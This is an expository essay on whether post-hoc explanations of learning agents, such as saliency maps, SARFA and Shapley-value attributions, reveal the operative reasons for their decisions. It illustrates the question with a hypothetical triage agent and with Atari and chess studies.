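# Do post-hoc explanations reveal the reasons behind the decisions of learning agents?

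## What would count as an agent's real reason?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an artificial system's decision that a person or program produces after the system has finished training or has made its choice. Examples include heat maps over an image, scores for each input, breakdowns of expected reward and a chatbot's own description of how it reached an answer. When a network learns what to do from rewards or data, nobody writes down its rule, so people can't look it up when a decision seems wrong. They turn to post-hoc explanations for the reason instead. Whether they find it depends partly on the method and partly on what they mean by a reason, since the word has at least three meanings.

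### Learning agents and value-laden choices

A learning agent is a system that has learned from rewards or data how to choose actions. Examples include game-playing networks, robots and language models. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by acting and collecting rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, a set of features such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It takes an action *a*, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The agent's policy, π, maps states to actions. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, π(*s*) = *a*, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(*a* | *s*). A value function estimates the total future reward, either from a state,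 V(*s*), or from taking a particular action in that state, Q(*s*, *a*).

Q-learning, one common way to learn such a function, leaves very little behind that resembles a reason. After each step the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available there. The number α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The bracketed term is the difference between the old forecast and a better-informed one. The forecasts improve over many steps, and the agent can take whichever action has the highest forecast. The procedure does not record why an action leads to reward. Any feature that helps to predict reward can influence the choice, whether or not a person would think it relevant.

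That matters most for value-laden choices, which trade off things people care about morally, such as one person's safety against another's. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) count a decision as moral when it concerns issues like harm and fairness. Their examples include predicting whether a criminal will reoffend and choosing a patient's treatment. People usually want such decisions to be made for the right reasons as well as to have good outcomes.

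A plausible explanation can fit every decision an agent has made and still be false. Suppose a hospital trains an agent to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. The agent receives the severity of each patient's condition and their insurance status, among other data. In the training records, by an accident of how the hospital admits people, every severe patient had insurance and no other patient did. The developers reward the agent for putting severe patients first. Putting insured patients first earns the same reward, so the training cannot favour one rule over the other, and this agent happens to learn to use only insurance status. When a journalist asks how the agent decides, the hospital replies that it treats the most severe patients first. That matches all the agent's decisions so far, but it is false because the agent does not use severity. Insurance status is a spurious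 signal, meaning a feature that went with the right answer in training but has no proper bearing on the task.

### Three senses of "reason"

Philosophers of action have long distinguished normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But the government may introduce the tax partly because certain ministers stand to profit as shareholders in a low-sugar drinks company. Its motivating reason then differs from the reason that justifies the tax.

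For learning agents, it helps to distinguish reasons slightly differently, because an agent need not have any view about what favours its actions. A justifying reason is a fact that would make the act right. A cited reason is what the agent or its maker offers when asked. An operative reason is a feature, aim or consideration that made a difference to the choice. In the triage case, severity justifies putting a patient first and is the reason the hospital cites, but insurance status made the difference. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) similarly extend motivating reasons to machines in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They drop the requirement of awareness and count as a motivating reason any information that plays a certain role in determining the system's output.

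AI research often blurs these senses. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) says that the field has not settled how to define "explanation" or "justification". It describes a normative explanation as a true answer to the question of why an act is, for example, right or wrong. The hospital could answer that question very well for any patient in its records without revealing anything about the agent.

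An operative reason has a more exact definition. A consideration is operative if changing it, while everything else stays the same, would change the choice or its probability. In the notation above, the insurance field is operative in state *s* if π(*a* | *s*) differs from π(*a* | *s′*), where *s′* is a copy of *s* with only that field altered. To find out, someone has to alter the field and run the agent again. Such a deliberate change, made to see whether the decision follows, is an intervention. For the triage agent, interventions create patients that the records never contained:

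| Patient | In the training records? | What the agent does | What "most severe first" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, insured | Yes | Sees first | Sees first |
| Mild, uninsured | Yes | Makes wait | Makes wait |
| Severe, uninsured | No | Makes wait | Sees first |
| Mild, insured | No | Sees first | Makes wait |

The hospital's account will fit the recorded patients no matter how many an investigator studies, but altering one record is enough to show that the account is wrong. Interventions like this can still miss a reason. If an agent would put a patient first on either of two grounds and both are present, removing only one doesn't change the decision. The investigator must remove both to discover that either matters.

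### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two properties at stake are usually called faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

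Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with experts' answers has the same defect. A doctor grading the hospital's account would compare it with how a good doctor decides, and so would give it full marks even if it misstated the real reason for the decision.

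An explanation can also help people work better without giving the agent's real reason. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the output when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

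An explanation can match an agent's decisions without revealing the reasons for them. Many researchers measure this match as fidelity, the share of decisions that a simple stand-in model reproduces. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this measure to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption fails in the triage case, where the rules "most severe first" and "insured first" both have a fidelity of 100 per cent because they give the same decisions for all the patients on record.

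Tests by intervention are better because an explanation can fail them. One family of tests erases parts of the input. If the features that an explanation ranks highest drove the decision, deleting them should change it (called comprehensiveness), and keeping only those features should preserve it (sufficiency). Deleting the severity field leaves the triage agent's queue unchanged, so the hospital's account fails. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adapts this idea to explanations in words. The experimenter adds one factor to a prompt, then records whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the factor. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the factor when the factor changed the decision, and only then. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of tools that describe a language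 model's internal states in sentences, argues that any check must be able to refute the explanation, since otherwise it would support almost any explanation.

None of this proves that an explanation is faithful. Explanations lose information because they simplify, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which an explanation misleads. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and over which range of inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks or models. An intervention can still show that a particular feature mattered in a particular case, which is enough for many purposes.

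### Explanations from outside and from inside

One way around the problem is to avoid needing a separate explanation. Saulières calls an explanation intrinsic when the policy itself is readable by design, for instance as a set of rules, and post-hoc when someone generates it after the learning phase. You can't tell which kind an explanation is from its form. A small decision tree may be the policy itself, in which case it shows the rule the agent acts on. Or it may be a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate an opaque network, in which case it shows how the imitation decides. Saulières's survey lists 54 works that build readable policies and 34 that build surrogates. Post-hoc methods also include feature attributions such as Shapley values, which divide an output among the input features. Agents built to act on explicit reasons, as in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency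 with GRACE* (2026), are at the intrinsic end.

If the triage agent had been a readable rule, "if insured, see first" would have alarmed the first person who opened the file. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg treat the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as one that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of many language networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers believed these weights showed how the network reasoned until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

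### Is a plausible rationale good enough?

The concern that a fluent explanation may miss the real cause of a decision predates learning agents. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, since outsiders who had only read about an experiment guessed much the same reasons as its participants gave. They conceded that the shoppers may just have wanted to avoid looking foolish, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) rejects the inference from the stocking study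 that introspection is untrustworthy. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found more accurate self-reports. They asked participants to choose between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, and then to report how heavily they had weighed each one. The reports correlated with the weights that best fitted the choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study, and the choosers were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. People therefore seem to have some access to how they choose, whereas a program that explains another program's decisions has only the access its designers give it.

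Some researchers have built such programs on purpose. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed that an agent's explanations should resemble what a human in control of the agent would most likely have offered. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, tried this on an agent that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog dodges traffic and crosses a river on logs. Human players explained each move aloud while the game paused, and the researchers trained a network to produce similar explanations from a game state and an action. They acknowledged that these rationales need not reveal the true decision process, and suggested adding other techniques where someone needs a deeper account. They hoped for explanations that non-experts would grasp at once, that would arrive in real time, and that would build confidence and rapport.

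A rationale can refer to information the agent never had. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning agent could play well while observing only a limited part of the board. They gave one version of their rationale generator a seven-by-seven window around the frog and another the whole board. The whole-board version could therefore cite a log that such an agent had never observed. It was also designed to give longer, more detailed rationales, which participants tended to prefer.

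In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) says an agent has explainable agency if it can provide the reasons for its activities on request. He argues that these reasons must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, so plausible post-hoc rationalisations don't count. The agent must therefore record the options it considered and its grounds for preferring one, then retrieve them when asked. He writes that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

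Langley describes a man who speeds through red lights while taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and afterwards explains that he put the friend's life above the traffic laws. If he would have driven the same way with a healthy passenger, the danger to his friend would still largely justify the drive, but his explanation would misreport why he drove that way. Anyone deciding whether to ride with him again would want to know that.

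Langley's standard would rule out most of the powerful agents now in use, which is a serious drawback, and it seems too strict for a game. A *Frogger* player who enjoys a friendly commentary loses nothing if it is partly fictional. Fiction becomes a problem when someone relies on the explanation to decide whether to trust or overrule the agent. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was correct.

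### Why responsibility needs the operative reason

Baum and colleagues arrive at a similar demand by asking who is to blame when a machine's advice leads to a wrong. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert rejects April, a Black applicant, because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women. Baum and colleagues rely on a widely discussed condition on moral responsibility, that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the descriptions that matter. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. Quite possibly nobody is, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap. An explanation that showed the part played by race, or by a stand-in such as a postcode,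 would put Herbert in a position to know and would make the decision properly his.

In the example, Herbert had April among his top three and the system did not. The system may be biased, or it may have learned that people with her profile soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which without knowing the system's reasons, so choosing between its selection and his own would be arbitrary. Knowing the reasons would let him work out whether the disagreement is about the facts or about how they bear on the decision.

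The same distinction shows why the hospital's false account is harmful. A nurse might find that the triage agent has sent an uninsured man with crushing chest pain to the back of the queue. The agent ignores severity, but if she believes that it ranks by severity, she will suspect a disagreement about the facts, wonder which test result she has missed, and perhaps defer to the agent. With no explanation, she would at least have known that she didn't know why the agent had put him there.

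Baum and colleagues require a reason explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the output, and they exclude confabulations. They also admit that a neural network may have no reasoning process of the relevant kind, or that the process may be hidden or too complex for people to understand. So they accept approximations, such as a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations on sufficiently similar inputs. This standard is more lenient than Langley's, and it may permit the triage error again. A stand-in that ranks by severity matches the agent on every patient the hospital has recorded. The approximation can reveal what the agent is doing only if the "similar inputs" include a patient on whom the two rules disagree, such as a severe patient without insurance or a mild one with it.

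## How do feature attributions explain a choice?

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores over it as a heat map, called a saliency map. They must first choose which of the agent's outputs to explain and what to compare the actual input with. Attribution methods differ mainly in these two choices, so two methods can score the same feature differently without either being wrong.

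### Gradients

One early method comes from image classifiers. If a classifier's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image it behaves roughly like one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) therefore takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel at that image and treats its size as the pixel's importance. For an agent, the forecast for an action takes the place of the classifier's score:

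*w* = ∂Q(*s*, *a*) / ∂*s*

A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how fast the forecast would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those where a small change would move the forecast most.

How a feature attribution explains a choice depends on which output the researcher picks. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with two separate streams. One estimates the value of the situation, V(*s*), and the other estimates each action's advantage, Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average. On the racing game *Enduro*, the gradient map for the value stream highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little unless a car was immediately in front. A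 researcher who wants to know why the agent swerved therefore needs the advantage map.

Gradients can mislead because they only describe the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the triage policy's output is a steep S-shaped curve in the insurance field, close to 1 for insured patients and close to 0 for everyone else. The curve is almost flat at both ends, so the gradient there is nearly zero, even though changing the field from insured to uninsured reverses the decision. Small changes to many pixels can also add up to an image that no camera or game would produce.

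### Blurring and removing things

Perturbation methods make a larger change and measure what happens. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of a video game screen at a time. They avoided covering regions with a grey square because the square adds edges and colours of its own, and might, for instance, make a classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. For a frame *I* and a location (*i*, *j*), the altered frame is

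*I′* = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*

Here *A* is a blurred copy of the frame, *M* is a mask that is strongest at (*i*, *j*) and fades with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If the ball in *Pong* is at that location, the blur makes the agent less certain where the ball is. The location's score is

S(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖ *z*(*I*) − *z*(*I′*) ‖²

where *z* is the list of raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities. The score measures how much removing information from that region changes the policy. Putting the agent's value estimate in place of *z* gives a second map. In *Space Invaders*, the policy map picked out a particular alien as the agent began to aim, and the value map picked out the target when a reward was imminent.

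Squaring the change removes its sign, and the formula pools the changes for all actions, including those the agent was unlikely to take. The method also blurs only the current frame, although these agents remember earlier ones. Just before a winning shot in *Pong*, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the ball's predictable movement, which meant the agent did not need to check its position in every frame. A low score therefore shows that the agent could do without the information in that frame, but the ball's position may still have influenced the decision through the agent's memory.

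Feature attribution has many variants. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares blurring parts of the input, covering them with solid patches, and RISE, which applies many random masks. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward through the network without altering the input, dividing the output score among the units of each layer while keeping the total constant. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer it for its sharper maps but caution that separate experiments are needed to establish that a policy uses a feature, because saliency alone cannot.

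Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, thought that maps of pixels were unintelligible to most people and scored whole objects instead. Their program finds each object on the screen, paints over it in the background colour and computes

*w* = Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*ₒ, *a*)

where *s*ₒ is the same screen without the object. This score keeps its sign. A positive score marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the forecast, and a negative score marks a "bad" one. Object saliency answers the question "How much does this object add to the reward the agent expects from this action?" That can differ from the question of why the agent chose the action. A ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* might lower the forecast for every direction equally and so make no difference to which way the agent turns.

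### SARFA: features specific to the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so object saliency marks it as important although it has no role in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn raises the value of a different move and leaves the value of the bishop move unchanged. This still changes the policy as a whole, so the measure used by Greydanus and colleagues highlights the pawn.

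Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the forecasts into shares that add up to 1. If *â* is the chosen action, its share is

P(*s*, *â*) = exp Q(*s*, *â*) / Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*)

with the sum running over all actions. The drop in this share when a feature disappears, Δ*p* = P(*s*, *â*) − P(*s′*, *â*), measures how specific the feature's effect is to the chosen action. SARFA then leaves out *â*, computes shares among the other actions, and measures how far these move. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Setting *K* = 1 / (1 + *D*) gives a number that falls as the disturbance among the other actions grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

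S = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

Invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the chosen move has a forecast of 2 and the only two alternatives have forecasts of 1 each.

| Piece removed | New forecasts (chosen move; others) | Object saliency | Δ*p* | *K* | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −3; −4, −4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight protecting the bishop | 0; 1, 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
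| Black pawn | 2; 3, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

SARFA gives the queen a score of zero and the knight the highest score, as a chess player would want. The pawn is also an operative reason for the choice, because without it another move would have had the highest forecast and the agent would have played that instead. SARFA lowers the pawn's score by design, since Puri and colleagues want features that bear on the chosen move itself. The reduction is slight here, as the score would be 0.50 if *K* were 1. This design makes sense for chess commentary but less sense for value-laden choices, where an agent may pick one option because of what is wrong with the others. An agent choosing among three patients might see Ann first because Ben's condition has stabilised. SARFA would discount the change in Ben's condition because it also affects how he compares with the third patient.

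Part of the evidence for SARFA is that its maps help people solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues gave forty players a set of puzzles. The players solved 72 per cent with SARFA maps and 57 per cent with no map, but only 41 per cent with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 25 per cent with object saliency maps. A map that highlights the pieces in the solution will help with a puzzle whether or not it shows how Stockfish found the move.

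### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time can miss a reason when another feature backs it up. Shapley values deal with this by trying every combination. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Let *v*(C) be what a group C achieves on its own. With *n* players in all, player *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (*n* − |C| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(C ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(C) ]

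where the sum runs over every group C that leaves out *i*, and |C| is the number of players in C. The second bracket is what *i* adds by joining the group. The first is a weight, and the formula as a whole gives the average of what *i* adds over all the orders in which the players could join.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so whichever party joins second gives the group its majority. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each receives one third of the credit despite the difference in seats.

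Shapley values are the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the difference between what all players achieve together and what is achieved with no players (efficiency). Players who always add the same amount receive the same share (symmetry), and players who never add anything receive zero (nullity). If two games are combined, the shares combine in the same proportions (linearity).

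In the framework of Beechey and colleagues, called SVERL, the players are the features of a state. The framework has three versions, because "what a group of features achieves" could refer to three quantities:

| What SVERL explains | What *v*(C) measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in C | What made this action more or less likely? |
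| Return | Reward the agent would go on to collect if it knew only C in this state and everything elsewhere | Which information helped the agent to do well? |
| Predicted value | Forecast of the return from C alone | Which information makes the forecast higher or lower? |

Attributions for an agent's action, its return (the total reward it collects) and its predicted value can differ. Beechey and colleagues describe a driverless car that turns right at a junction because a road sign points right. The sign gets credit for the turn but none for the return, because the left-hand road is equally short. In their noughts-and-crosses example, the agent must block an opponent who is about to win. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the return, because the agent needs that information to avoid losing. Every square gets zero credit for the predicted value, because both sides play perfectly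 and the prediction is a draw whatever the board looks like.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to an agent's value function. According to Beechey and colleagues, the resulting scores explain the function's predictions, and reading them as explanations of behaviour risks misunderstanding the agent. In the noughts-and-crosses game, someone who read them that way would conclude that nothing on the board affected the agent's choice of move.

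### Filling in absent features

All three versions depend on what the agent would do with incomplete information, but a trained policy accepts only complete inputs. Retraining the agent without some features would produce a different agent. A special "missing" value would not work either, because the agent never learned how to respond to it. Post-hoc methods usually fill the gaps in one of two ways, both of which use values from real cases and average the resulting outputs.

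Conditional filling infers the absent features from the present ones. It averages over the cases that match what is known:

*v*(C) = E[ π(*a* | S) | S matches *s* on C ]

Independent filling keeps the known features and draws the rest from all cases, whether or not they go together:

*v*(C) = E[ π(*a* | *s* on C, S elsewhere) ]

Researchers also call these the observational and the interventional (or marginal) approaches. The choice between them can determine whether a feature gets any credit.

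The triage agent decides by insurance alone. Its output is 1 for "see first" and 0 for "make wait". Suppose half the patients on record are severe and insured and the other half are mild and uninsured, so the average output is 0.5. To explain the agent's output of 1 for a severe, insured patient, the attribution must divide the difference from the average, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, between severity and insurance.

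| What is known about the patient | *v* with conditional filling | *v* with independent filling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Insured | 1 | 1 |
| Severe and insured | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the second row. Conditional filling draws the insurance status from severe patients only, all of whom had insurance, so the output is 1. Independent filling keeps "severe" but draws the insurance status from all patients, half of whom are insured, so the average output is 0.5.

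With two features there are two orders of joining, each with a weight of one half. Conditional filling gives:

- Severity: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25
- Insurance: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

Independent filling gives:

- Severity: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0
- Insurance: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

In each line, the first bracket is what the feature adds when it joins first, and the second is what it adds when the other feature is already known. Both calculations are correct. The conditional one measures how much learning a fact helps someone predict what the agent will do. Severity and insurance always go together in the records, so either fact is enough to make the prediction. The independent one measures how much the agent's output depends on what is in a field. The agent never uses the severity field, so severity scores zero. A hospital that published the conditional scores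 could truthfully report that severity accounted for half of the decision's departure from the average, and most readers would take this to mean that the agent considers severity.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use essentially the same calculation to argue for independent filling. They distinguish a real-world feature from the corresponding entry in the program's input. Severity and insurance may be linked in the world, but someone can type any combination of them into the program, and only the entries cause its output. To find the effect of one entry, the investigator should set it and leave the others as they usually are, as independent filling does.

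Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional filling. Independent filling can create states that could never occur, such as an impossible board position, and they consider the agent's response to such a state uninterpretable. They add that neural networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so guaranteeing zero attribution for unused features is less useful than it seems.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, then set each applicant's features to the average in order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent filling, because conditional filling had assigned credit to features that the model did not use. They also simulated a search for the 40 genes,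 out of 1,000, that determined the response to a drug. The aim there was to learn about biology, with the model only a means to do so, and conditional filling found more of the right genes.

Conditional filling can also expose a stand-in for a forbidden feature. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths, body mass index still received credit because it correlates with features such as waist size. Race could likewise receive credit in a lending model that does not use it as an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites redlining, the refusal of services to certain neighbourhoods, as the classic case of such a proxy. The paper finds serious difficulties with both approaches, because conditional filling requires a further model of how the features are related and independent filling gives the original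 model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Independent filling is the better way to find operative reasons in the triage case. It creates the combinations of feature values missing from the records, which are the ones that reveal the agent's rule, and a real patient could have one of them. The objection about impossible states is stronger for a game screen, where a random mixture of pixels may not match anything the agent could encounter.

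### Making the computation affordable

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion groups of features, and each needs an average over the possible states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) replace most of this computation with two neural networks in a method called FastSVERL.

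To explain actions, one network learns to predict the policy's output from inputs with some features hidden. Many states look identical once those features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average of the policy's outputs across those states, which is what conditional filling requires. A second network learns to output a score for every feature, such that the scores of any group C add up as nearly as possible to *v*(C) − *v*(∅), where *v*(∅) is the value with no features known. A final correction makes the scores of all the features add up to the right total. After training, the second network computes the scores for a state in a single pass. Explaining the return takes a third network, which estimates how much reward the agent would collect after acting on partial information in one state.

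Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on a small version of the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, with eight features and 53 states, where they could also compute the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about as many updates as in smaller versions. At that size, the explanation of one learned system is the output of another, and nobody can compute the true values to check it. The result therefore shows that the method runs at scale, but not how accurate it is there. They also found that replacing the first network with a single sampled state halved the training time in the small game.

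### What a correct attribution leaves out

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. For example, they can miss how the agent uses a feature. Suppose three other triage agents are trained on the same records. One sees patients first if they are severe or insured, and another only if they are both. The third adds half a point for each feature and uses the total as the probability of seeing the patient first. For a severe, insured patient, independent filling gives severity and insurance 0.25 each under all three rules. But a severe patient without insurance would be seen first with probability 1 under the first rule, 0 under the second and 0.5 under the third.

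Attributions can also fail to show which way a feature pushes the choice. A map of squared changes that highlights a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* looks the same whether the agent is fleeing the ghost or chasing it. Shapley values have signs, which are easy to read in simple cases. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) note in *ReShap* that if an agent's two actions are coded as −1 and 1, a positive score means that the feature pushes towards the action coded as 1. But the sign applies only to one value of the feature in one state. If a patient's age of 70 has a positive score, the agent may favour older patients or everyone except the middle-aged.

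The scores also explain only departures from the average. One of Qian and colleagues' *Ms. Pac-Man* agents always took the same action, and its scores were negligible for every feature. A triage agent that turned everyone away would also get zero for every feature, although people would badly want its behaviour explained.

Attributions do not identify an agent's aim either. One hospital might reward its agent for treating severe patients first, and another for bringing in revenue. If both agents learn to follow insurance status, their attributions will be identical, because the calculation uses only the policy and the patient data. Finding out what reward an agent predicts from an action requires other methods, such as reward decomposition, which splits that prediction into separate kinds of reward.

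Finally, an attribution does not describe the steps that follow an action. SVERL's scores for the return depend on those steps, but they compress the future into one number and divide that number among features of the present state. In the chess position, SARFA highlights the knight that protects the bishop. A chess player can see that the knight matters because, without it, the opponent could capture the bishop and escape the trap. The map does not show those moves, so a beginner would have to guess why the knight matters.

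## Do attributions show what the policy responds to?

If an attribution map highlights a feature because the agent relies on it, then changing that feature should change what the agent does. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such predictions on game-playing agents. They first searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

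Some of the claims were untestable. According to one paper, an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest* had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. But a test can be very simple. In one of the three exceptions, maps suggested that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and made its usual moves.

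### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues argue that perturbation maps rely on the wrong interventions for most claims about agents. A game program keeps a state, a record of where the ball is, which bricks remain and what the score is. It draws a picture from that state, and the agent's network turns the picture into action scores. Blurring a patch changes the picture but not the state. The blurred picture is usually one the game could never draw, so nothing in training determined how the network should respond to it. Also, people make claims about tunnels, enemies and scores, and blurring pixels need not add, remove or move any of these.

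Atrey and colleagues therefore edited the game's state and had the game render the new image. They used ToyBox, which contains versions of several Atari games built for such experiments. The edits had to be narrow. Moving the player's character across the board, for example, also changes its distance from everything else, so the experimenter can't tell which change had the effect.

Atrey and colleagues first examined *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A player who digs a tunnel through the wall can send the ball behind it and clear many bricks at once. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the maps should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. The researchers slid the bricks sideways, and in a further test moved the ball and paddle too. The highlighting on the tunnel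 grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. This heavy dependence on location is evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The agent might still aim at some tunnels, because the experiment didn't measure where it sent the ball.

The second case was *Amidar*, a game like *Pac-Man* in which the agent must cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the agent's own character, although a human player would ignore it when choosing a path. *Amidar* unfolds the same way every time, so the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent's rewards changed in all four conditions, typically because it died early,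 but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For object saliency, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper describes all but one of these as statistically insignificant, but three of the four are significant according to the figures in its appendix, so the relationship was weak but probably real.

The *Amidar* map correctly highlighted the score, since changing the score did change how well the agent played. But the strength of the highlighting was almost useless for predicting how much a particular change would harm the agent's play.

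In the third case, enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Object saliency showed no consistent link with distance. In blur-based maps, nearer enemies tended to be more salient during ordinary play, and the correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the link was no longer detectable for four of the five enemies. Something else that varied during play had probably produced the correlation.

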